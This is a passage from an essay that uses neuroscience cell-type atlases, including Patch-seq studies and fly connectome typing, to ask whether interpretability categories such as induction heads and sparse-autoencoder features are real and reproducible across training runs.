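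With a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of two and four, they formed earlier and had higher prefix-matching scores. The ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while the models with a weight of four often had three. This is strong evidence that repeated sequences in the training text cause induction heads to form. However, removing these tokens also changed how the heads responded to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets, and the models had only about 3 million parameters.

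Wang and Murfet compare their method to morphogens, the chemical signals that guide embryonic cells to become different cell types. The comparison suggests sorting parts by what caused them to form. An induction head would then be any head that forms because the training text repeats itself. But another of their experiments shows that the same data can produce different mechanisms. They trained small transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. The training set left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but incorrect nesting, such as "))((", so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the number of opening and closing parentheses.

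We can tell which method a model has learned only by testing it on the omitted strings. Wang and Murfet trained 100 models on the set without these strings, varying the random starting point and the order of the examples. Most of the models counted, but some checked the nesting. Sorting mechanisms by the data that produced them would put all of these together, even though the two methods give opposite answers on "))((".

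Adding data could change how many models learned each solution. When Wang and Murfet added strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses, all 100 models learned to count. When they added strings that had nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but were mostly out of order, more models learned to check the nesting, and average accuracy on the omitted strings rose from 0.31 to 0.50. They had predicted this second shift because they expected the new strings to make the counting solution more complex, but the strings instead made the nesting solution simpler.

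### Where real descent exists

None of these histories is descent in Hennig's sense. Separate runs share no ancestor, so a head in one run has no inherited link to the head with the same number in another. In the four runs of the two-layer model, the second layer's induction heads were heads 6 and 7 in one run, head 0 in another, head 6 in the third and heads 1 and 3 in the fourth, numbering from zero. By the strict definition, these heads are all analogous. The runs share an architecture and a body of training text, so their induction heads are like a trait that evolved independently in animals that started out similar and lived in similar places.

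Descent in the strict sense does occur when a developer makes one model from another. In fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished base model further, for example to follow instructions or write code. Each head in the new model starts as an exact copy of the head in the same position in the old one. A researcher can therefore match the heads of the two models without measuring anything, which biologists can rarely do with organs.

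Hennig's rules then apply naturally. Suppose a company fine-tunes a base model into a chat model, which two other companies turn into a medical assistant and a programming assistant. If a head first learned to recognise harmful requests in the chat model, both assistants inherited this role, so the role is homologous. If the two companies had instead started from the base model, and the same head had learned the role separately in each assistant, the head would still be homologous but the role would only be analogous, as with the wings of bats and birds.

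A part inherited from a base model may change its function during fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash and colleagues (2024) examined how a Llama model with 7 billion parameters tracks which object is in which box. They found largely the same circuit in the base model and several fine-tuned versions, and concluded that fine-tuning had mostly improved an existing mechanism. This is encouraging, but it concerns one task, and fine-tuning meant to change a behaviour might alter the circuit more. A part's label in the base model is a good hypothesis about its function in models derived from it, and a researcher can test that hypothesis by repeating the ablation.

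Features are harder to trace than heads because they have no fixed positions. Separate SAEs trained on two models may learn different dictionaries even where the models do not differ. One solution is a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on both models, in which each entry has one direction for the base model and another for the fine-tuned one. An entry whose base-model direction has almost zero length appears to be new. In 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, and showed that the usual training penalty made many features inherited from the base model look unique to the chat model. A different training method greatly reduced the problem.

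Some methods of building models give heads a more complicated ancestry. Developers sometimes build a larger model by copying the layers of a smaller one and then training the result further. A head and its copy can take on different jobs, much as a duplicated gene can acquire a new function while the original keeps the old one. Developers also average the weights of several fine-tuned models, which gives each head more than one parent. In distillation, a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an old one. If the new model starts from random weights, its heads do not descend from the old model's heads, even if both models answer every question in the same way.

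### Histories that nobody can check

The main practical obstacle to sorting parts by development is that most developers don't publish checkpoints. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction and function-vector heads in twelve models but traced the heads' development only in the seven Pythia models. The other five were versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2, whose developers released only the finished weights. The other studies of heads over training relied on Pythia or OLMo, whose developers publish checkpoints for research, or on small models the researchers trained themselves. The companies with the strongest commercial models generally publish neither checkpoints nor weights. They could study development internally if they keep enough checkpoints, but outside researchers could not repeat the work.

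Tracing a part's causes in the training data is even more demanding, because it requires the training text and enough computing power to retrain the model. Descent through fine-tuning is easier to study, since many developers of open models release both a base version and a chat version. Comparing them shows what changed, but not how the base model's parts arose.

Fly biologists work around a similar lack of records by inferring a neuron's origin from the genes it expresses as an adult. Interpretability researchers do not yet know whether a head's final weights also preserve evidence of its history. Function-vector heads typically have induction scores around the 90th to 95th percentile, which could be a remnant of their earlier role as induction heads. But the two functions might instead require some of the same mechanisms, in which case a head that had never been an induction head would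 score highly too. A researcher with only the finished model could not tell which explanation was true of a particular head.

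## How atlases of brain cells handle criteria that disagree

Biologists can group neurons by gene expression, shape, electrical behaviour or connections, and each property can produce different groups. They argued for decades about which property should decide a neuron's type. They had little evidence on how often the groupings conflict, because most experiments measured only one or two properties of each cell. A large project funded by the US National Institutes of Health set out to measure all of them. Callaway, Dong and colleagues (2021) describe its first product, an atlas of a brain region that controls movement, in *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex*. They wanted a classification that would hold across measurements and across mice, marmosets and humans.

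### Three measurements of one neuron

Patch-seq is a technique for recording the electrical behaviour, shape and gene expression of the same neuron. As part of the project, Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020), in *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, used it on neurons from 266 mice. They worked through the same steps for each cell:

1. Cut a thin slice of living brain and seal the tip of a glass pipette onto a neuron.
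2. Inject pulses of current, each slightly stronger than the last, and record how the cell fires.
3. Let a marker chemical spread from the pipette into the cell's branches.
4. Suck out some of the cell's contents, usually with the nucleus, and sequence the RNA.
5. Stain the slice so that the marker shows up, and trace the cell's shape by hand under a microscope.

The researchers sequenced 1,329 neurons and traced the shapes of 646. A parallel study had already sorted neurons from the same region into 90 types by gene expression, so they assigned each cell to the type whose average expression it matched best rather than clustering the cells afresh. After they dropped the cells that matched poorly, the remaining 1,227 covered 77 of the 90 types. They could then ask whether neurons of the same expression type also fire alike and have similar shapes.

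The expression types belong to broader families, and Scala and colleagues tested seven of these first. They used a program to predict each cell's family from the ten cells most similar to it. When the program compared cells by their firing, it was usually right, but it often confused two families of excitatory neurons (neurons that make other cells more likely to fire). These two families send their signals to different parts of the brain, but their firing overlapped strongly, even when the researchers repeated the recordings at body temperature. When the program compared cells by shape, it was worse at distinguishing the families of inhibitory neurons, which make other cells less likely to fire. It was most accurate when it used both firing and shape. The families are therefore real by several criteria, although neither firing nor shape alone separates all of them.

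Within a family, the researchers rarely found separate clusters, and one type blended into the next. Types with similar gene expression also tended to fire similarly. Across 200 pairs of types from the same family, the difference in gene expression had a correlation of 0.60 with the difference in firing. In one family of excitatory neurons that spans most of the cortex's depth, gene expression changes gradually with depth, without a break at the borders between layers, even though the standard names assign the family's types to separate layers.

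Some cell types were exceptions. Chandelier cells, a kind of inhibitory neuron, were distinct from their relatives in gene expression and varied little in shape or firing. Another type was intermediate between two inhibitory families on all three measures. Scala and colleagues suggest that the tree of cortical cell types looks more like a banana tree, with a few large leaves, than an olive tree, with many small ones.

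Measurement error can make distinct clusters look like one, and the researchers accept that technical problems may explain some of the variation they saw within types. But random errors in recording a cell's firing would be unrelated to its gene expression, so they would weaken the correlation between the two. The true correlation is therefore probably higher than 0.60.

### How finely to divide

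One response to continuous variation is to divide cells only as finely as the measurements agree. Zeng describes a second Patch-seq study that did this for inhibitory neurons in the visual cortex. It defined combined types, broader than expression types but narrower than families, so that a cell's gene expression, firing and shape could predict one another. Yang, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report in *Identity crisis* that this left 28 types, compared with 60 by gene expression alone.

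A cell type defined by combining several kinds of measurement is valid only for those measurements. Zeng reports that excitatory neurons within one family send their long fibres to widely varying sets of targets, and that these differences do not readily match the types defined by gene expression. In the hypothalamus, the neurons that become active during a given behaviour often belong to many expression types. The mouse retina is the strongest example of agreement, because independent studies of anatomy, function and gene expression each found about 130 types of neuron.

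Even a single criterion, such as electrical behaviour, can give different results depending on how it is measured. *Flexible Cellular Phenotypes Retain a Shared Type-Level Organization across Response Regimes* (Yang, 2026) reanalysed recordings from more than 4,000 inhibitory neurons in the mouse visual cortex. The original experimenters had stimulated the cells with a long pulse of current, a gradually rising current and a brief pulse. For each stimulus, Yang found the 15 cells whose responses were most like a given cell's. On average, fewer than one of the 15 stayed the same when the stimulus changed. Noise explains some of this change but not all of it, because two halves of the long-pulse recordings had two or three of the 15 in common.

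The relations between types were more stable. Yang measured the distance between the average responses of each pair of 57 expression types, and these distances had correlations of 0.46 to 0.66 from one stimulus to another, compared with 0.34 to 0.43 for pairs of individual cells. Some of the difference comes from averaging, which cancels out the peculiarities of single cells. When Yang averaged only ten cells per type, the lowest correlation fell to 0.33, no higher than for individual cells. Interpretability researchers change the stimulus in a similar way when they score attention heads on ordinary text instead of random strings, so a head's nearest neighbours may differ between the two.

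### Types that did not recur in a second brain

Researchers could run a stricter test in fruit flies by checking whether cell types proposed from one fly's brain existed in another's. An earlier connectome, the hemibrain, covers about half the brain of one female fly. Researchers had sorted its neurons into 5,235 types, mainly by shape, and had divided some of these further by wiring. About nine tenths of the types were new to science, so the only evidence for them came from one side of one fly's brain.

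Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, labelled the 139,255 neurons in the complete brain of a second fly. They predicted that if a hemibrain type was real, they would find a distinct group of neurons with the same properties on both sides of the new brain.

| Result for the hemibrain type | Number of types | Share |
|---|---|---|
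| Found as described | 2,920 | 56% |
| Found after merging it with another type or splitting it | 664 | 13% |
| Not reliably found | 1,651 | 32% |

After checking a sample by hand, Schlegel and colleagues estimated that 99 percent of hemibrain neurons have a counterpart of very similar shape in the second brain. But the boundaries between types did not recur. Some neighbouring types formed what the researchers call "daisy-chains", in which A resembles B, B resembles C and C resembles D, but A and D are plainly different. One brain may happen to have a gap between B and C, while the next has a gap somewhere else. Neurons cut off at the edge of the hemibrain explain only some of the failures to match types. The researchers found only 14 percent of the finer types based on wiring again, the lowest rate of all.

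The hemibrain team had split groups when in doubt because they thought other researchers could easily merge them later. Schlegel and colleagues set aside the old labels for 897 neurons in the fly's navigation centre and sorted them again using both brains. They found 114 types where the hemibrain had 146. For about a third of the types, merging or splitting the old groups was not enough, and the neurons had to be regrouped. With only one brain to study, even experts had found it hard to tell differences between types from differences between individual cells.

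### A definition that needs two brains

Schlegel and colleagues responded by redefining a cell type as a group of neurons, each of which resembles a group of neurons in another brain more closely than it resembles any other neuron in its own brain. This definition judges differences within one animal against the variation between animals.

Suppose one fly has neurons P and Q, and another has P′ and Q′. If P is more similar to P′ than to Q, and Q is more similar to Q′ than to P, then P and Q count as separate types, because the difference between them is greater than the variation between flies. If P is instead more similar to Q than to any neuron in the other brain, the difference between P and Q may just be individual variation.

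Taken literally, this definition works only for types with a single neuron on each side of the brain, which make up 59 percent of the types the researchers matched. Other types have several neurons, or hundreds, and two of them in one brain may well resemble each other more than either resembles any neuron in another brain. The literal definition would then exclude them.

The researchers avoid this problem by comparing clusters instead of single neurons. They pool the neurons from three half-brains (the hemibrain and the two sides of the new brain) and build a tree that joins similar neurons first. They then look for the smallest clusters with roughly equal numbers of neurons from each half-brain, which they call "balanced". If dividing a cluster would leave one part with neurons from only one fly, they keep the larger cluster, because the division reflects a difference between the flies.

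One hemibrain type, AOTU063, has six neurons in each of the three half-brains compared. Clustering by shape puts all 18 neurons in one group, but clustering by wiring divides them into two. Each of these two groups has the same number of neurons from every half-brain, so the wiring difference is not a quirk of one brain. Schlegel and colleagues concluded that the type should be split.

The rule determines where to cut the tree, which ordinary clustering leaves to the user. It requires a complete record of each brain, since equal numbers would mean little if researchers had sampled the neurons unevenly. Its weakness is that it assumes a type has about the same number of cells in every animal. This is usually true of flies, but the second brain has nearly twice as many of one kind of Kenyon cell, a neuron involved in memory, as the hemibrain. Strictly requiring balance could reject a real type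 like this one. The researchers also reviewed the clusters by hand, so the published types depend partly on expert judgement.

The finished atlas has 8,453 types, but many of them have not been confirmed in two brains. The hemibrain supplied 3,643 of them, which recur in the second fly. Another 4,581 are new, and most of these are in regions that the hemibrain doesn't cover, so the evidence for them comes from the two sides of a single brain. Both sides have the same genes and developed under much the same conditions, so a peculiarity of one fly can appear on both, as the extra Kenyon cells did. Schlegel and colleagues

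added the hemibrain as a third half-brain to check the new types in the regions it does cover, and 70 percent of those held up with at most minor changes.

The atlas also combines criteria that can conflict. Schlegel and colleagues first matched neurons by shape, which is consistent from brain to brain, though sometimes imprecise. They then used the matched neurons as landmarks for comparing the connections of the rest. Wiring distinguishes neurons more finely, but comparing it within one brain can pick out features that no other brain has. The researchers do not count neurons with similar connections as one type if they come from different developmental lineages or release different chemical signals. When they searched for new types, they therefore clustered the neurons of each hemilineage separately. A neuron's origin limits which types it can belong to, and the researchers use its shape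 and wiring to choose among them.

### Types and states

Two measurements of the same cell can also disagree because the cell has changed. Biologists distinguish a cell's type, which is supposed to last, from its state, which is a temporary condition or a response to its surroundings. Microglia, the brain's immune cells, look fairly uniform in a healthy adult but take on many states in disease. A classification that doesn't account for state could split one type into several.

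Gene-expression data make this mistake especially likely because they record each cell at a single moment. The Transmitter's *Where do cell states end and cell types begin?* mentions unpublished work in which a clustering algorithm picked out neurons in the middle of a seizure. It also describes a method by Dylan Kotliar and colleagues that assumes a cell can run more than one programme of gene expression at once. They applied it to mice that had been in darkness or in light, and found programmes linked to neural activity both within single types and across several. A method like this can give a cell both a type and a state, whereas ordinary clustering puts it in one group.

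Zeng suggests comparing cells at different times and under different conditions to see which clusters appear, disappear or shift. She also thinks it reasonable to assume that changes of state are usually gradual and changes of type more abrupt. That assumption is risky within families of cortical neurons, where types also vary gradually.

Yang and colleagues studied the problem by removing neurons from their surroundings. They took cells from the cortex of newborn mice, grew them in a dish for two weeks and sequenced the RNA of 14,723 of them. Eight computer programs then compared the cells with neurons from intact mouse brains and voted on a label for each. All the major families were still present. The best match was with mice 14 days old, for which about 80 percent of the cells fell in clusters where the programs largely agreed. But the cultured neurons made more use of genes for metabolism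 and building proteins, and less use of genes for signalling between neurons. Two groups of cells matched no known family with any confidence. (The data from the cultured cells were also of lower quality than the brain data, which may account for some of the differences.)

The researchers then asked whether a small set of genes related to function would give the same groups as the standard labels. They clustered the cells again using only 172 genes for ion channels, the proteins that let charged atoms cross a cell's membrane and so shape its firing. To compare these clusters with the labels, they used the adjusted Rand index, the measure that Nellen and colleagues applied to groupings of neurons in the visual cortex. It is calculated from pairs of cells:

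index = (a − e) ÷ (m − e)

Here a is the number of pairs that are together in both groupings, and e is the number that would be together in both by chance, given the sizes of the groups. To get m, count the pairs that are together in each grouping and average the two counts. The value of a can equal m only if the two groupings are identical.

Suppose six cells have labels that divide them into two groups of three, while a clustering algorithm puts the first two cells in one cluster and the other four in another. Six cells make 15 pairs. The labels put 6 pairs together, the clusters put 7 together, and 4 pairs are together in both. By chance we would expect 6 × 7 ÷ 15, or 2.8. The adjusted Rand index subtracts this from both the actual overlap and the average of 6 and 7, which gives (4 − 2.8) ÷ (6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32, even though moving one cell would make the groupings identical.

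The ion-channel clusters matched the labels well for inhibitory neurons, with an index of 0.77, but the index was only 0.12 for excitatory neurons and 0.24 for all the neurons together. Yang and colleagues explain that inhibitory types have distinctive firing patterns and so need particular combinations of channels. Excitatory types may depend more on their surroundings. Several of them are named after layers of the cortex, which don't exist in a dish.

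Two groupings can have a low index without conflicting. If an algorithm split two labelled groups of four cells into four pairs, without mixing the labels, the index would be just 0.36. Some of the disagreement over excitatory neurons could come from clusters that subdivide the labels, or from errors in the labels, since the excitatory families were less distinct in culture. The high index for inhibitory neurons shows that genes closely tied to firing carry much of the information in the standard labels for those cells. It does not show that independent criteria agree, because both groupings come from the same RNA.

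The distinction between type and state is simpler for a finished language model, because running the model does not change its weights. If an attention head attends differently in two texts, that is a difference in state. During training the weights change, so researchers who see a head take on a new function have to decide whether its type has changed.

### One concept with many criteria

Some biologists think that criteria can disagree without casting doubt on the underlying concept. The best-known version of this view is Kevin de Queiroz's account of species. Doyle explains that de Queiroz separated what a species is from how biologists recognise one. On the most widely accepted version of the concept, a species is a lineage that evolves separately from others. Looking different, living in a different habitat and no longer interbreeding are criteria that serve as evidence that a lineage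 has separated.

When one species splits into two, the new lineages acquire these properties one at a time, in an order that varies. De Queiroz called this period a "gray zone". Biologists agree on the number of species before and after it, but during it, one who goes by appearance may count two while another who goes by interbreeding counts one, even though both have the same idea of what a species is.

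Doyle asks whether cell types might work the same way. That would explain why the criteria agree on broad families but not on fine types. Zeng suggests that the major branches in the tree of cell types reflect early divisions in evolution and the minor branches more recent ones, so the fine types might still be in a gray zone.

Cell biologists have no shared concept of a cell type for the criteria to be evidence of. Arendt and colleagues define a cell type by its separate evolution. In an earlier paper, Zeng and Joshua Sanes defined a type of neuron as a population of neurons with properties similar to each other's and different from those of other neurons. Some disagreements between criteria will also persist. Two diverging species should eventually meet every criterion for being separate species, but the worm's dopamine neurons will continue to have similar gene expression and separate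 lineages.

Attention heads in separately trained models are an even harder case, because no lineage connects them. Interpretability researchers could choose another concept, such as the algorithm a head carries out, and treat attention patterns and ablations as evidence for it. That would help reconcile the conflicting measurements, but only for researchers who accepted that concept.

### Properties with a common cause

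The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a kind of category called a homeostatic property cluster, whose members share many properties, though no single property is essential. Some mechanism makes the properties occur together, so the category is more than a convenient list. For species, the mechanism might be the exchange of genes within a population, which keeps its members similar in many ways.

Doyle reports that Matthew Slater, another philosopher, adapted this account to cell types. Slater argued that cell types lack the kind of essence that chemical elements have. Such an essence would be an internal property that all members of a type share, that nothing else has, and that explains the members' other similarities. A cluster of properties doesn't have to meet all these conditions. The master regulators described earlier are plausible candidates for the mechanism, since they control many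 genes together.

Induction heads fit this account fairly well. The name began as a loose label for behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, which is how Boyd's categories begin. A head that has the right attention pattern but copies only weakly would be a marginal member, not evidence that the category was badly defined. To complete the account, researchers would need to explain why training tends to produce the attention pattern and the copying in the same head. A likely reason is that attending to the right token reduces the model's error only if the head also copies information from that token.

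But a common cause can make properties vary together without dividing things into groups. Within a family of cortical neurons, firing and gene expression change together, presumably because some of the same genes influence both, yet there are no gaps between the types. Knowing the mechanism would explain the correlation without showing where one type ends and the next begins. Some biologists therefore suggest treating cell types as fuzzy sets, so that a cell can belong partly to one type and partly to another. That describes a continuum more accurately, but anyone counting the cells of a type must still choose a cut-off.

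### A classification for each purpose

Pluralists hold that different purposes call for different classifications and that none of them is the correct one. Zeng and Sanes described their own definition as provisional, and Doyle calls it explicitly pluralistic, because expression types are only one of several legitimate ways to classify neurons. A geneticist who wants to label certain cells in a living mouse needs types that differ in gene expression. Someone modelling a circuit may care more about connections, and for that purpose a classification is good if the model works. Schlegel and colleagues mention a successful model of much of the fly's visual system that needed only 734 adjustable parameters, because it gave the same settings to all neurons of the same connectome-defined type.

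Arendt and colleagues object that a classification based on similarity within one species fails when biologists compare species. If a mouse neuron differs from its nearest equivalent in a lizard, an old type may have changed or a new one may have evolved. Biologists cannot tell which happened from similarity alone. A pluralist can reply that evolutionary questions need evolutionary types, as Arendt's group itself proposes.

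That reply leaves a more general problem. Findings about a type defined by one rule may not hold for a type defined by another. For example, a disease that kills neurons of a certain expression type may spare some neurons with the same wiring, or kill some with different wiring. The risk of wrongly applying a finding from one classification to another is greatest when both use the same names. Pluralism also makes it easy to defend a poor classification by saying that it suits some purpose, so anyone who uses a classification should have to state its purpose and show that the types serve it.

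For broad families of neurons, the choice between these three views makes little practical difference, because most criteria give the same groups. For finer types, the evidence favours pluralism, at least for now, because biologists have not agreed on an underlying concept and the common causes they know of do not show where one type ends and another begins. But the atlases also show that pluralists can do more than keep separate lists. They can use Patch-seq to measure how well one classification predicts another, and they can compare two fly brains to discard types that do not recur and so serve no purpose.

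Careful naming also helps. Neuroscientists now write "t-type" for a type based on gene expression and "MET type" for one that combines shape, firing and gene expression. The fly atlas's accompanying tables list a neuron's hemibrain type and its corrected type in separate columns. Interpretability researchers could similarly record "induction head by attention" and "induction head by ablation" as separate labels and report how many heads in a model have both.

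## Testing whether a proposed type of network part is real

Some parts of a network will usually fit any rule written to define a type. To show that the type is more than a convenient group, researchers need evidence that the definition does not already contain. They can retrain the model from a different seed and check whether the type recurs. They can sort the parts by a different rule and check whether the same ones group together. They can also test a prediction that doesn't follow from the definition, such as that heads chosen for their attention patterns will also matter to a certain task. Recurrence is the most basic test, and about a third of the neuron types that experts found in one fly's brain did not recur when researchers examined a second.

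### What two runs might share

The order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary, so a researcher who retrains a model can't expect to find the same head in the same place. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five other ways parts of two models might correspond. Trott took the idea from neurophysiologists, who compare cells by gene expression, function, timing and wiring.

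| Axis of correspondence | Two heads correspond if |
|---|---|
| Functional | they do the same job |
| Developmental | they appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | they are at a similar depth, counted in layers or as a fraction of the whole |
| Relational | they interact with other parts in the same way, as when both read from a previous-token head |
| Configurational | they occupy a similar region of weight space or activity space |

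The developmental axis covers only timing, so two heads can match on it even if different training data produced them. Trott treats a shared function as the minimum for saying that two circuits do the same thing. He adds the other axes because matches on several of them make it more credible that the circuits are the same, and a difference can be informative, as when the same function appears later in one model than in another. He considers induction heads promising because they tend to match in function, timing, relations and relative depth.

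Trott tried out the developmental and positional axes on previous-token heads, which he calls 1-back heads. He used nine runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which makes 36 models. At 16 checkpoints of each model, he measured every head on sentences from ten English stories:

score = (1/(n − 1)) × the sum of A(i, i − 1) for i from 2 to n

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that position i gives to the position before it. He then followed the highest score of any head in each model.

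That score began to climb at roughly 512 to 2,000 training steps, and a single curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95 percent of the variation. The curves of two runs of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99. In larger models, the score rose slightly earlier and more steeply, and peaked higher. The heads' positions were less regular. In the smallest model, the strongest heads appeared in layer 3 or layer 4 depending on the run, and positions matched even less across models of different sizes.

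The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, since any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. The agreement on when the rise begins is better evidence, because the definition of a previous-token head doesn't include timing. But Trott tracked the best head at each checkpoint, which may not be the same head throughout, and he didn't ablate any of them. His results support a statistical type that recurs with consistent timing. They don't show that heads of this type share a function, and Xu's comparison of three models is a reason to doubt that they do.

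### How well heads match across runs

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, looked for counterparts of every head, whatever its type. They trained 26 versions of a small GPT-style model. Of these, 24 had two, four or eight layers, and the researchers trained each of them 50 times from different seeds. The other two were versions of the 12-layer GPT-2 small, with five runs each. To score a head, they took these steps:

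1. Run a text through the head's model and a second run of the same version, and record the attention grids of the head and of every head in the same layer of the second run.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the head's grid and each of the others. It is 1 for identical grids and 0 for grids with no attention in common.
3. Average each similarity over 100 texts.
4. Keep the highest average, which belongs to the head's best match.
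5. Repeat with every other run, and average the best matches.

If s(h, j) is the average similarity from step 3 and N is the number of runs, then

stability of h = (1/(N − 1)) × the sum, over the other runs, of the largest s(h, j)

In one version with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. In the deeper versions, the least stable layer was generally near the middle, and the gap between the most and least stable layers widened with depth. Allowing matches with heads in any layer of the other run raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still matched best with a head in the same layer, though middle-layer heads matched neighbouring layers more often than the rest did.

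Bali and colleagues then set each head's output to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In the deeper layers, removing the heads that were hardest to match across runs tended to do the most damage. The correlations within single layers were small and noisy, but if the pattern holds, a catalogue limited to heads that recur in every run would leave out some of the most important ones.

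Stability also depends on how the model is trained. Half of the versions used Adam, a standard training method, and the other half used AdamW, which also shrinks the weights a little at each step (weight decay). With AdamW, heads were clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without layers of neurons, while prediction quality hardly changed. The researchers suspect that weight decay helps by limiting weight growth, because layers with larger query weights were usually less stable. This evidence is uneven, since the correlation between query weight size and stability ranges from −0.03 to −0.84 in the eight-layer models and is always 1 or −1 in the two-layer models, where it comes from only two points.

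### When a good match means little

A best-match score can be high partly because the text is short. For example, one head might always attend to the previous token, while another spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones. The cosine similarity of their attention grids is 0.68 on a text of five tokens but 0.30 on a text of 50. All heads look somewhat alike at the start of a text because the first token can attend only to itself, and the second only to itself and the first. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened their texts from 5 to 50 tokens, and attributed this to the greater variety of interactions between tokens. Part of the fall probably occurs because the first few tokens make up a smaller share of a longer text.

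A more serious problem arises when the heads in a layer are all alike. If all eight heads attend mostly to the first token, each will have an excellent match in every other run, but its neighbours would match equally well. Bali and colleagues measured how similar each head was to the others in its layer. Heads were most alike in the early and late layers, where stability was also highest, and most distinctive in the middle layers, where it was lowest. The first layer's score of 1.0 may therefore show only that its heads are interchangeable. A distinctive head in the fifth layer has only one plausible counterpart in another run, so its lower score doesn't prove that it is less reproducible.

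Similar heads could also help explain why unstable heads seemed more important. A head with near-duplicates in its layer is easy to match, so it counts as stable, and removing it does little harm to the model because the duplicates remain. Stable heads would then look dispensable even if instability itself did not make a head important.

The cross-brain rule from the fly atlas corrects for this by comparing a part's best match in another run with the most similar part in its own run. Suppose one run has heads A1 and A2 and another has B1 and B2.

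| Head | Best match in the other run | Most similar head in its own run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | B1, at 0.91 | A2, at 0.60 | passes |
| A2 | B2, at 0.55 | A1, at 0.60 | fails |

A1 is far more like B1 than like any other head in its own run. A2 is more like A1 than like any head in the other run, so there is no good evidence that it belongs to a type of its own. The test has no fixed threshold. A2's match of 0.55 with a head in the other run would have been enough if its similarity to A1 had been only 0.50.

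In the layer where every head attends to the first token, each head might match a head in another run at 0.95 but its neighbours in the same layer at 0.97. All eight would then fail, even though they score higher than A1. They are best treated as one type with eight members, and the researcher should apply the rule to the group, as the fly researchers did with clusters of neurons. The fly researchers also required roughly equal numbers in each brain, which would work less well for heads, since even runs of the same small model can differ in how many induction heads they have.

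A2's failure might be bad luck, since there were only two runs and a third could contain a closer match. The share of runs in which a head passes would be more informative. Bali and colleagues have released the weights of all their models, so anyone could calculate it.

### Features that change with the seed

Features raise a further difficulty because the SAE that finds them also depends on a random seed, so two SAEs can find different features in the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, each with a dictionary of 32,768 features. They used the same text in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed.

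An SAE stores two lists of weights for each feature. The encoder weights determine when the feature is active, and the decoder weights are its direction in the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize their total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 percent of features met this test. For a larger SAE on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of each one's features appeared in none of the others.

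Some of the unshared features are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automated test gave that description a score of 0.87 out of 1, although the feature's partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A clear description is therefore not evidence that a feature will recur. Nor is it evidence that the model has learned anything. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Automated descriptions of the features could still score well, but the share of features that recurred from one SAE to the next fell sharply.

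The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity because they added information it had been missing. Others made the reconstruction worse because they repeated information it already had. The researchers also trained an SAE on another SAE's dictionary, and it split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

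They explain such compound features with an example of coloured shapes. To describe three colours and three shapes, an SAE can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. With a larger dictionary, it can use nine, one for each combination, and only one has to be active. Training favours having few active features, so the larger SAE may learn "blue square" rather than "blue" and "square", even though the combined feature adds no new information. Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not provide a unique and complete list of basic features, and that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task.

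Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they prove that if a model's activity is a sparse sum of basic features, then under certain conditions sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of increasing size will recover more and more of those features, starting with the most common. They tested this on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers for search and comparison. About 70 percent of the features in SAEs with about 4,000 entries had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,000 entries. When two SAEs were trained on different collections of text, between 26 and 59 percent of the features matched.

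The two sets of results are compatible. Seventy percent of the features in the smallest dictionary would make up only about 2 percent of the largest, so a core of common features can persist while most of a large dictionary varies with the seed. Consistent with this, Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. A type based on a common feature is therefore more likely to be real than one based on a rare feature.

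### Unstable features in a stable region

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted, for each feature, how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature with a similar decoder direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). This rule is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it compares only decoder directions. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, while about a tenth reappeared in 5 percent or fewer. These unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them harmed the SAE's reconstruction much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity.

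An unstable feature might be noise, or it might be one of many ways to describe something that every SAE finds. Gerasimov and colleagues tested the second possibility by building artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 known features. They let 80 of the features point in any direction but confined the other 20 to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, since an SAE can describe a crowded plane in many equally good ways.

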